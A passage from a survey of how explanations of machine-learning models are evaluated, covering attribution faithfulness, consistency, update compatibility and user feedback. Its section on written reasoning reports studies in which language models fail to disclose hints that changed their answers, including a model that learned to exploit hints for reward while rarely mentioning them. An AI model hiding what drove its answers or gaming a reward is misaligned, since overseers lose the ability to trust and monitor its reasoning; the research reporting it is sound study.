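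Song, Cha and Seo (2023) weaken even that argument in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred saliency maps before running the test. Blurring uses no information about the network or the picture, so it can't make a map more informative about the network. Yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another crude smoothing filter did so in 74. Smoothing gathers scattered pixels into solid patches, and deleting a patch destroys more of a picture than deleting the same number of scattered pixels. With photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 62% when they deleted 90% of the pixels at random, but only 5% when they deleted one random rectangle of the same area. The test treats lower accuracy after retraining as a sign of a better explanation, so it would rate the random rectangle as an excellent one.

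A tester can avoid some of these difficulties by starting from a model whose reasoning is known. Nauta and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In one, the tester applies the explanation method to a readable model, such as a small decision tree, and compares the explanation with the model itself. In the other, the tester builds artificial data that leave a model only one sensible way to succeed. One research team generated pictures of flowers whose categories differed only in the colour of certain parts, then checked whether the explanations pointed to those parts. This test has a clear right answer if the network learned the intended rule. A method that succeeds on artificial flowers may still fail on a large network trained on ordinary data.

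### When either of two features is enough

Deletion tests usually score features one at a time. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumes the parts of an input contribute independently, and a very small model can violate that assumption.

Take an alarm connected to two smoke detectors, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 if a detector senses smoke and 0 if it doesn't. The alarm sounds if either detector is on, so $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$. Both detectors are on, and the baseline for comparison is the state with both off. Switching off either detector alone makes no difference:

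$$f(1,1)-f(0,1)=1-1=0,\qquad f(1,1)-f(1,0)=1-1=0$$

A deletion test therefore gives each detector a score of 0, and the explanation lists no cause for an alarm that is plainly sounding.

Many attribution methods rule this out by requiring the scores to add up. If $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, the requirement is

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-f(\text{baseline})$$

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call this property completeness and allow the baseline to be an average over many inputs. "Additive completeness" is a less misleading name, because scores can add up correctly and still leave out most of what a user wants to know. In the alarm example, completeness requires the scores to sum to 1 − 0 = 1, but the two deletion scores sum to 0.

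Shapley values meet the requirement. They come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. The method switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over every possible order. For the first detector there are two orders:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(1,1)-f(0,1)\big]=\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0)=0.5$$

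The second detector also gets 0.5, and the total is 1. Integrated Gradients would reach the same total, but its split is arbitrary here. The two inputs are equal all along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the maximum has no gradient where its inputs are equal, so the split depends on the software's tie-breaking rule.

The deletion scores and the Shapley values are both accurate, but they are useful for different questions. A technician can use the zeros to see that the alarm would keep sounding if one detector failed, while someone dividing responsibility for the noise between the two identical detectors can use the halves. A test that compares scores with the effect of single deletions would mark the Shapley values as unfaithful, and a test of additive completeness would mark the deletion scores as wrong. Which explanation of the alarm is more faithful therefore depends on the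 question being asked. On real models, too, attribution methods often identify different features as important.

The conflict disappears if the explanation scores the two detectors as a pair. Switching both off takes the output from 1 to 0, so the pair gets a score of 1 either way. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes such group scores for neural networks. It proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed.

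### What attributions can't reveal about changes

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial analysis that interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' overall survival. They prove that it is not safe to draw this kind of conclusion from the scores alone.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income alone. It gives an applicant who earns $50,000 a score of 0.6 and the baseline applicant, who earns $20,000, a score of 0.4. Because income is the only feature, additive completeness requires its attribution to be 0.2, the difference between the two scores. These scores are consistent with a model in which the score rises steadily with income, but also with one in which it peaks at $40,000 and is falling at $50,000. The applicant would get the same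 explanation from either model, but earning slightly more would raise her score under the first and lower it under the second.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers every attribution method that is additively complete and also linear, which means that when a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had alone. SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, meets both requirements, and so does Integrated Gradients. There are two further conditions:

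- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. An all-black baseline image normally satisfies this.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to behave in either of the ways under consideration near the input, and to bend freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Now suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as "rising" and "falling", and has any rule at all for deciding from the attribution. Let specificity be the chance that she correctly recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity the chance that she correctly recognises the second, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

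$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin flip is right half the time in each case, so its two success rates already add up to 1. The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it farther away to give the attribution any chosen value.

The guarantee concerns the least favourable model, so real trained networks might be easier. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at the area around the input, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method did well on images, but the experiments treated each pixel as a feature, and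 few users would want to know the effect of changing a single pixel.

The theorem leaves several possibilities open. If the model is linear, common attribution methods describe it exactly. The plain gradient can reliably show how a model responds to sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. If there is a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change, the check would never raise a false alarm and would catch over 90% of real cases. The loan applicant's question takes only one run, in which the lender enters $51,000 and reads off the new score.

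### Convincing findings from untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. A scan covers so many locations that some will seem to respond by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for that.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It collects cases in which standard methods, including saliency maps tested by Adebayo and colleagues, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Sparse autoencoders have also found apparently meaningful features in random networks.

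The paper's remedy turns the weight-randomisation test into a statistical one. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network, then runs it again on $B$ copies of the network with random weights. If $k$ of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, this gives 1/101, or about 0.01. A small value means that random weights would rarely produce a result this strong.

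The paper applies this test to probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's internal activations. Researchers often take an accurate probe as evidence that the network represents the property. The first probe used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. It did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained BERT from the random copies at any of them. A probe for grammatical categories passed the test only at the middle layers.

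These results make the probe's accuracy poor evidence of anything BERT learned to compute, because random layers still keep different words apart, and a probe can learn for itself that "dreadful" tends to appear in bad reviews. The other layers may still contain the information. A third finding held up better in the comparison with randomised layers. Probes could predict the location of places around the world from the activations of the language model Pythia-160m, and in its final layers they did clearly better than with randomised layers, even though the random versions kept the trained representations of individual words.

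*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. Its example has the same structure as the smoke alarm. Two internal parts each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. An explanation that includes only the first part predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that includes only the second. Preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help, because the two are the same size. But a researcher can rule out the first explanation by forcing the second part on while the input is off. The output comes on, although the first explanation predicts that it stays off. Forcing the first part on rules out the second explanation in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both parts.

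The paper therefore recommends more interventions of this kind. Where several explanations still fit, researchers should report all of them with a measure of uncertainty instead of picking one. Many published findings would then look less tidy, but readers could see how much of an explanation comes from the network and how much from the analyst's choices.

### The written reasoning of language models

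Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The text is easy to read and usually sounds sensible, so it scores well on plausibility. Researchers test its faithfulness by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

*CRoS* (2026), which presents a training method intended to make written reasoning more faithful, uses a careful version of the test. It starts with open-ended questions that the model answers correctly, adds a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and keeps only the cases in which the model switches to that answer. Because the questions aren't multiple choice, the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. A second language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it includes an explicit acknowledgment of the hint's influence. The score is the share of switches for which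 it does.

In early tests, reasoning models usually failed to acknowledge hints that had influenced their answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended their test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did.

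The rate of acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint, so a single faithfulness score for a model hides large differences. Across the models Young tested, the rate was 53.9% for hints that exploited the tendency to agree with a user and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. In another experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones when solving logic puzzles.

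The rates also depend on who or what judges whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint. Young had earlier applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on agreeing with the user, two of the classifiers gave the same verdict hardly more often than chance. Small differences between models or studies may therefore come from the choice of classifier.

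It matters even more whether the reader sees the model's thinking or only its answer. Many models produce thinking followed by a shorter answer, and some products show users only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the result. The models mentioned the hint only in the thinking in 55.4% of these cases, in both the thinking and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. Someone who read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. However, the study searched for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it, so the figures for the thinking text probably overstate how often models disclose the hint's influence.

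The hint test mostly checks completeness, and only whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If the reasoning omits the hint, it is incomplete. If it also invents a justification for the hinted answer, it is unfaithful as well. But reasoning that mentions the hint may still contain steps that played no part in producing the answer. Researchers can test these steps by editing them. Young describes an experiment by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The answers depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks and much less in others.

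Jacovi and Goldberg anticipated this sort of mixed result. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can nearly always find a case where it fails. They therefore wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, instead of asking whether it is faithful at all. How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its use. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model even if it records the computation imperfectly, as long as it tends to contain signs of dangerous behaviour. But Chen and colleagues found evidence against relying on this. They trained a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and when the model learned to exploit hints to earn the reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

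## Consistency: whether explanations and behaviour stay the same when they should

"Consistency" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a system can be consistent in one sense but not in the others. For the hockey classifier they are:

- Repeatability: running an explanation method twice on the same message gives the same explanation.
- Explanation stability: two nearly identical messages get nearly identical explanations.
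- Agreement between methods: different explanation methods pick out the same words in a message.
- Backward compatibility: after an update, the classifier still gets right the messages it got right before.

*Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) uses "consistency" only for repeatability and calls explanation stability "continuity". It adds separability, which requires different cases to get different explanations. Without this requirement, a method that highlighted "Stanley" in every message would count as perfectly stable.

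### Explaining the same input twice

LIME, a widely used explanation method, makes random variations of an input, collects the model's predictions for them and fits a small linear model to the results, whose weights are the explanation. Each run makes new variations, so the weights can change. *S-LIME* (2021) reports that even the top three features changed order across repeated runs on a single case from a breast cancer dataset.

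Researchers measure repeatability by comparing many runs. The *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes two indices, one for whether the runs select the same features and one for whether they give those features the same weights. *BayLIME* (2020) compares how the runs rank the features, using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Kendall's W is based only on rankings, not the sizes of the scores, so *BayLIME* also measures how much each score varies.

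Using more variations per run would make LIME's explanations more consistent, but each variation requires another prediction from the model, and these predictions take up most of the running time. The number needed is also hard to know in advance, so *S-LIME* sets it automatically for each case. A developer could instead fix the random seed so that every run gives the same explanation, but that explanation would still depend on an arbitrary sample.

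SHAP has a similar problem. To calculate a Shapley value, it fills in absent features with values from a background sample of other cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant. In one run, the top three reasons are credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. In another run, with the same model and applicant, they are savings, current account status and credit history.

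One study ran SHAP five times per case, with a new background sample of 100 cases each time, and compared every pair of runs. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs. Results were much more consistent on two smaller datasets, where the usual top feature came first in about 96–97% of runs.

An inconsistency between explanations can show up on one measure but not on another. For example, two features might score 0.051 and 0.049 in one run and 0.049 and 0.051 in the next. The scores barely change, but a bank that tells applicants the main reason for a rejection would give a different reason. Hwang and colleagues found that the ordinary distance between score lists almost never exceeded their threshold for substantial disagreement, while measures based on rankings often did.

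A repeatable method can also be consistently inaccurate. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background with a compressed summary of the data, the runs agreed much better. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, the scores were roughly three to eight times as far from those calculated with the full training data as they were with the random background. They accept that this gap isn't necessarily an error, because scores from a compressed background may measure something slightly different. They advise running SHAP several times and reporting how much the rankings vary.

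### Explaining two similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation of one input should remain roughly valid for its close neighbours. If $e(x)$ is the list of feature scores for input $x$, their measure is

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

A local Lipschitz estimate divides the distance between two explanations by the distance between their inputs. The tester searches within a radius $\epsilon$ of the input $x$ for the neighbour $x'$ that makes this ratio largest. Inputs made of categories, such as the type of criminal charge, cannot change by tiny amounts, so the tester compares real cases that lie close together. No particular value counts as good, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the measure only to compare methods.

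They found that most methods did badly. Adding slight noise to pictures of handwritten digits barely moved a network's confidence but changed the explanations considerably. A barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked remarkably different. LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than gradient-based methods. Some of this may come from random differences between runs, which become large ratios when the tester divides them by the tiny distance between inputs.

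An unstable explanation can still be correct. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's income score $x_1$ if her repayment record $x_3$ is below 0.5, and her savings score $x_2$ otherwise:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x_1 & \text{if } x_3<0.5\\ x_2 & \text{if } x_3\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

Two applicants both have $x_1=x_2=0.6$, so the model gives each of them 0.6. Their repayment records are 0.49 and 0.51. The plain gradient gives income and savings the scores (1, 0) for one applicant and (0, 1) for the other, and gives the repayment record zero for both. The ratio is

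$$\frac{\sqrt{(1-0)^2+(0-1)^2}}{0.51-0.49}=\frac{1.414}{0.02}\approx 71$$

With records of 0.499 and 0.501 it would be about 707, and it grows without limit as the records approach 0.5. Yet both explanations are faithful, because the model did use income for one applicant and savings for the other. Similar explanations would misdescribe at least one calculation. Faithfulness and stability therefore conflict whenever the model is unstable, at least for explanations that cover one input at a time. A statement of the whole rule would be faithful and identical for both applicants.

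Some methods gain stability by averaging. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages their gradients. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 54% of the copies of the applicant at 0.49 stay below the threshold, so her scores become roughly (0.54, 0.46). The other applicant gets (0.46, 0.54), and the ratio falls below 6. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that this ratio is always bounded for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME. The bound is looser for models with steeper gradients and tighter when the method adds more noise. But the averaged scores wrongly suggest that the lender blends income and savings.

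Whether averaging is worthwhile depends on what the reader wants to know. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, but only in some pictures. Someone debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes the noise, while someone using it to learn about the objects wants the features that matter consistently across similar pictures. For the second person, the explanation may need to be more stable than the model. The lender's developers, like the person debugging, need to see an abrupt switch from income to savings because it may be a mistake.

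### When explanation methods disagree

Researchers have also studied how far different explanation methods agree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all said that the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the top features, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

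Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method's top three words for a hockey prediction are, in order, "Stanley" (for hockey), "canadian" (for) and "player" (against). Another method gives "Stanley", "player" and "canadian", all for hockey.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top words that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
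| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists and push the same way | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of word pairs in the same relative order | 2/3 |

The same two explanations can agree completely by one measure but only one-third by two others, so saying that methods "agree" means little without naming the measure.

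The researchers compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on criminal-justice records from COMPAS, German credit applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions of the picture, had a rank correlation of about 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

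Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons were about the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, which makes it plausible but is not evidence that it is faithful to the model. Of the 14 participants who said they met such disagreements in their own work, seven had personal rules of thumb for choosing, five had no clear way to choose, and two used a measure such as fidelity.

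Practice was still fragmented in 2026. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Feature attribution was the most popular kind of explanation, but the respondents named 16 different techniques for it.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the alarm with two smoke detectors, deletion scores and Shapley values differ because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that this is true of much of the reported disagreement, including the common comparison of plain gradients with SHAP. It recommends checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, that they treat absent features the same way and use the same baseline, and that sampling error isn't distorting either result. Disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks.

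Most of the pairs of methods that Krishna and colleagues compared calculate different quantities, so their experiments are weaker evidence that the methods are unreliable. Knowing this doesn't help their participants much, because they still had two conflicting charts and no agreed way to choose between them.

Researchers have responded to disagreement between explanations in several ways. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for groups of inputs within which different explanations agree, so that users know where the choice of method matters less. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model and builds a visual tool for comparing explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training objective. This may make the model easier to explain, but its explanations still need to be tested for faithfulness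 because two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

### When equally accurate models have different explanations

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. Many different models can be about equally accurate, which statisticians call the "Rashomon effect". This helps developers who are looking for a readable model among them, but it does not help someone who wants a single account of why they were refused a loan.

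*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares explanations from four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression, a linear model, trained on 24 datasets. It includes only cases for which all five models made the same prediction. Even so, the rank correlation between two models' explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Among COMPAS defendants whom both kinds of model rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in a tree-based model and age in the logistic regression.

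The study probably overstates how much equally good models disagree. The logistic regression was right 79.2% of the time and the tree-based models about 82%, so they weren't quite equally accurate. Thackshanaramana also calculated SHAP values with one algorithm for the trees and another for the logistic regression, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method. On five datasets, the same comparison with LIME for every model gave a gap of 0.08 instead of 0.26. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear approximations.

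Models of the same type can differ too. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks in batches of 100 and changed one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a small margin of the best. They measured the share of test cases on which at least two of these networks disagreed and, where two networks agreed, how many of their most important features matched.

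Changing the initial weights often left fewer networks within the margin, but those networks disagreed more about individual cases. On tabular data it also generally produced the least overlap in important features. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their predictions or explanations will vary.

When two models give the same answers but have different explanations, making the explanations match would often be a mistake. Thackshanaramana found that sex was among the top three features for a logistic regression that predicts income, but not for a tree-based model that gave the same answers. If the attributions are right, an auditor looking for discrimination needs to see that difference. Neither explanation shows what determines people's incomes, and neither can be used to explain the other model's decisions.

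Differences between predictions are harder to defend. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Black and colleagues, who describe a "crisis of justifiability" when one model rejects a loan application that an equally accurate model would have approved. The applicant can reasonably ask why the lender used that model. They may also get a different answer next year only because the lender has retrained the model.

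### Updates that make a system better and a team worse

Someone who works with a model for a long time learns where it tends to fail. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a program's predictions for elderly patients. An update raises the program's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its remaining errors are now among elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting its predictions for them.

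They measure the problem with a compatibility score. For an old model $h_1$ and a new model $h_2$,

$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{cases that both models get right}}{\text{cases that } h_1 \text{ gets right}}$$

Suppose the old model gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 85. If the new model is right on 72 of the original 80, the score is 72/80 = 0.9. The new model has fixed 13 old errors and made 8 new ones. With the same accuracy, the score could range from 65/80, or about 0.81, if all 15 of the new model's errors are on cases the old model got right, to 1, if they are all on cases the old model also got wrong.

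Bansal and colleagues built a game to test whether new errors matter to people. Online workers checked objects for defects with help from a program called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answer would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

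Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, after which Marvin might fail only on small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. These workers lost 16 cents for each mistake while they learned the new pattern of errors, and they did worse than they would have done with no update. The game was designed so that nobody could become an expert at the task itself. An incompatible update might do less harm to a doctor who can recognise a bad prediction without help.

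Ordinary retraining often produces incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples, then retrained them on 5,000. All the models improved, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a logistic regression that predicts deaths in hospital. The updated version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old version had got right.

They propose adding a penalty to the training objective:

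$$L_c=L+\lambda_c D$$

$L$ is the usual measure of error, and $D$ counts the new model's error again on examples that the old model got right. A larger $\lambda_c$ penalises new errors more heavily. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) adapted the objective to individual users, which improved the trade-off by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users.

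Language models have the same problem, and their developers update them often. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study "negative flips", which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The rate of negative flips among questions the old version got right is one minus the compatibility score. They examined five updates to small open models released between 2023 and 2025. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points but also caused some negative flips. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, while Qwen3 answered the howler monkey.

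Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that a new answer might be a negative flip, such as low confidence or a large change in the model's probabilities. No single sign worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. In the three cases they discuss, this recovered some lost answers but gave a clear overall gain in only one, because the old version also got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

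Reverting entirely to the old version can be even worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used language models to judge whether search results were relevant. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. A different prompt produced much higher losses for nearly every family of models, so a developer can't assume that a prompt written for one version will suit the next.

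These studies count wrong answers but, unlike Bansal and colleagues' study, don't test whether people perform worse after the update. The harm probably depends on whether users have learned to rely on the answers that changed.

An update should sometimes change what a model does. Bansal and colleagues considered penalising any departure from the old model's predictions, but this also pushes the new model to copy old mistakes. Their compatibility score therefore counts only cases the old model got right. The score can still be misleading if the data misrepresent which predictions are right. In the pneumonia records, the old model's low-risk predictions counted as correct for asthma patients who had survived because of aggressive treatment. Removing the asthma link could have caused some of the new model's predictions for these patients to be counted as errors, lowering the compatibility score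 even though the change made the model safer to use.

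## Responsiveness: whether a correction changes the model as intended

The researchers who removed the asthma link from the pneumonia model could edit the model themselves. Most users can only give feedback and see what the system does with it. How well the system responds depends on:

- Adherence: whether the model changes in the way the feedback asked for.
- Update stability: whether behaviour that the feedback didn't concern stays the same.
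- Update speed: how long the user waits to see the result.

Suppose a user of the hockey classifier raises the baseball bar for "canadian" to correct the misfiled Blue Jays message. The update adheres to her feedback if that message moves to the baseball folder, but it is unstable if forty messages about Canadian hockey teams move too. If each update takes 20 seconds, she can try far fewer corrections in half an hour than if the result appears immediately.

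The dissertation *Designing for the Human in the Loop* traces adherence and stability to an early study of a system for sorting documents by topic. A transparent model lets users see both. In *Digging into User Control*, Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the example of someone who tells a house-price model to ignore a house's colour and later gets an explanation that includes it. Without the explanation, she might never have known that her correction had failed.

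### Changing the explanation, the data or the model

Some systems respond to feedback without changing the model at all. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe Glass-Box, a voice-operated program that explains loan decisions. Its model is a decision tree that rates applicants as good or bad credit risks. Visitors to their demonstrations picked one of ten fictional applicants and questioned the rating:

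- "Why?" returns the shortest change to the applicant's details that would have reversed the rating.
- "Why despite?" does the same but leaves out any features the visitor names.
- "Why given?" returns a change that must involve the named features.
- "What if?" lets the visitor propose a change and hear the new rating.

An applicant who can't change her age could ask Glass-Box to leave it out of the explanation, and might learn that a shorter loan would have been approved. She could also ask whether the decision was fair, and the program would check whether changing a protected feature, such as age, would have reversed it. But the conversation doesn't change the decision tree. If the tree treats older applicants unfairly, she has grounds for a complaint but can't correct it. She could also easily think that leaving age out of the explanation has stopped the lender from using it.

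Sokol and Flach wanted people to be able to customise explanations. They contrasted this with EluciDebug, where feedback changes the model but the form of the explanation is fixed.

Feedback can also change the training data. Teso and colleagues describe CAIPI, a method that makes several copies of a misclassified example, randomises the features the user marked as irrelevant, and keeps the correct label. For the Blue Jays message, it would add copies with random counts of "canadian", all labelled as baseball, and retrain the classifier. The model learns from these copies that the label doesn't depend on that word. This works with almost any kind of model, but the extra examples take up storage and the user has to wait for retraining.

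A third option is to change the model's parameters or training objective. Developers can also leave the model alone and correct its outputs afterwards. In one such system that Teso and colleagues review, users edit rules that approximate the model, such as changing an age threshold from 26 to 30, and the program applies their edits to new cases. This avoids retraining, but the results get worse as the edited rules move further from what the model does.

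### The principles of explanatory debugging

Kulesza and colleagues call their approach explanatory debugging: the program explains a prediction, and the user corrects the program by correcting the explanation. They propose seven principles for such systems, three about explaining and four about correcting.

| Principle | What it requires | How EluciDebug applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Be sound | Don't describe the model as simpler than it is | Shows the words and folder sizes that produced each prediction |
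| Be complete | Don't leave out important information | Lists every word the classifier can use |
| Don't overwhelm | Keep the explanation short enough to follow | Starts with only ten words |
| Be actionable | Let users correct the explanation itself | Lets users add, remove and reweight words in the list |
| Be reversible | Make harmful changes easy to undo | Offers unlimited undo for changes to the word list |
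| Always honour feedback | Don't appear to disregard what users say | Uses both folder labels and word weights in the model |
| Show incremental changes | Let users see the effect of each correction | Marks changed predictions and confidence levels |

A complete explanation of a large model would overwhelm most people. Kulesza and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a model that works with very few features. In their tests, the classifier did no better with 50 automatically selected words than with ten. Few tasks can be done with so few features, and Teso and colleagues found in 2022 that no general method satisfied all the principles.

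Undo is useful only if users can tell which change caused the problem, and that may be difficult after a long session. *A User-Centered, Interactive, Human-in-the-Loop Topic Modelling System* (Fang, Alqazlan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this difficulty with an interface that lets users record and compare every step they take.

Honouring feedback may be the hardest principle to follow. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats by Yang and Newman, in which people were less willing to keep giving feedback if the thermostat seemed not to use it. But a system can use only the kinds of feedback that its model can represent. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues found that people who corrected paper mock-ups suggested combinations of words, relationships between messages and wholesale changes to the algorithm, as well as new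 features and weights. The researchers concluded that learning algorithms would need several extensions to use all of these suggestions.

EluciDebug has the same limitation. Its classifier scores each word separately, so it cannot represent the rule "'canadian' suggests hockey unless 'jays' also appears". The user could add "jays" to the list with a heavy weight toward baseball, which would fix many of the same messages, but she would have to work out that workaround herself.

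### How a dragged bar changes a probability

When a user drags a word's bar upwards, EluciDebug treats it as if the word had appeared more often in that folder. The classifier estimates the probability of word $n$ in folder $c$ as

$$\Pr(w_n\mid c)=\frac{p_{nc}+F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc}+\sum_x F_{xc}}$$

$F_{nc}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The program adds a small constant $p_{nc}$, usually 1, to each count, as if the word had occurred that many more times. Statisticians call $p_{nc}$ a prior because it represents an assumption made before any data is counted. The sums run over all the words in the vocabulary.

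Take a vocabulary of 50 words and a baseball folder that contains 100 occurrences of them, three of which are "canadian". With every prior at 1, the probability of "canadian" is

$$\frac{1+3}{50+100}=\frac{4}{150}\approx 0.027$$

If the user's adjustment raises its prior to 5, the sum of the priors goes from 50 to 54 and the probability becomes

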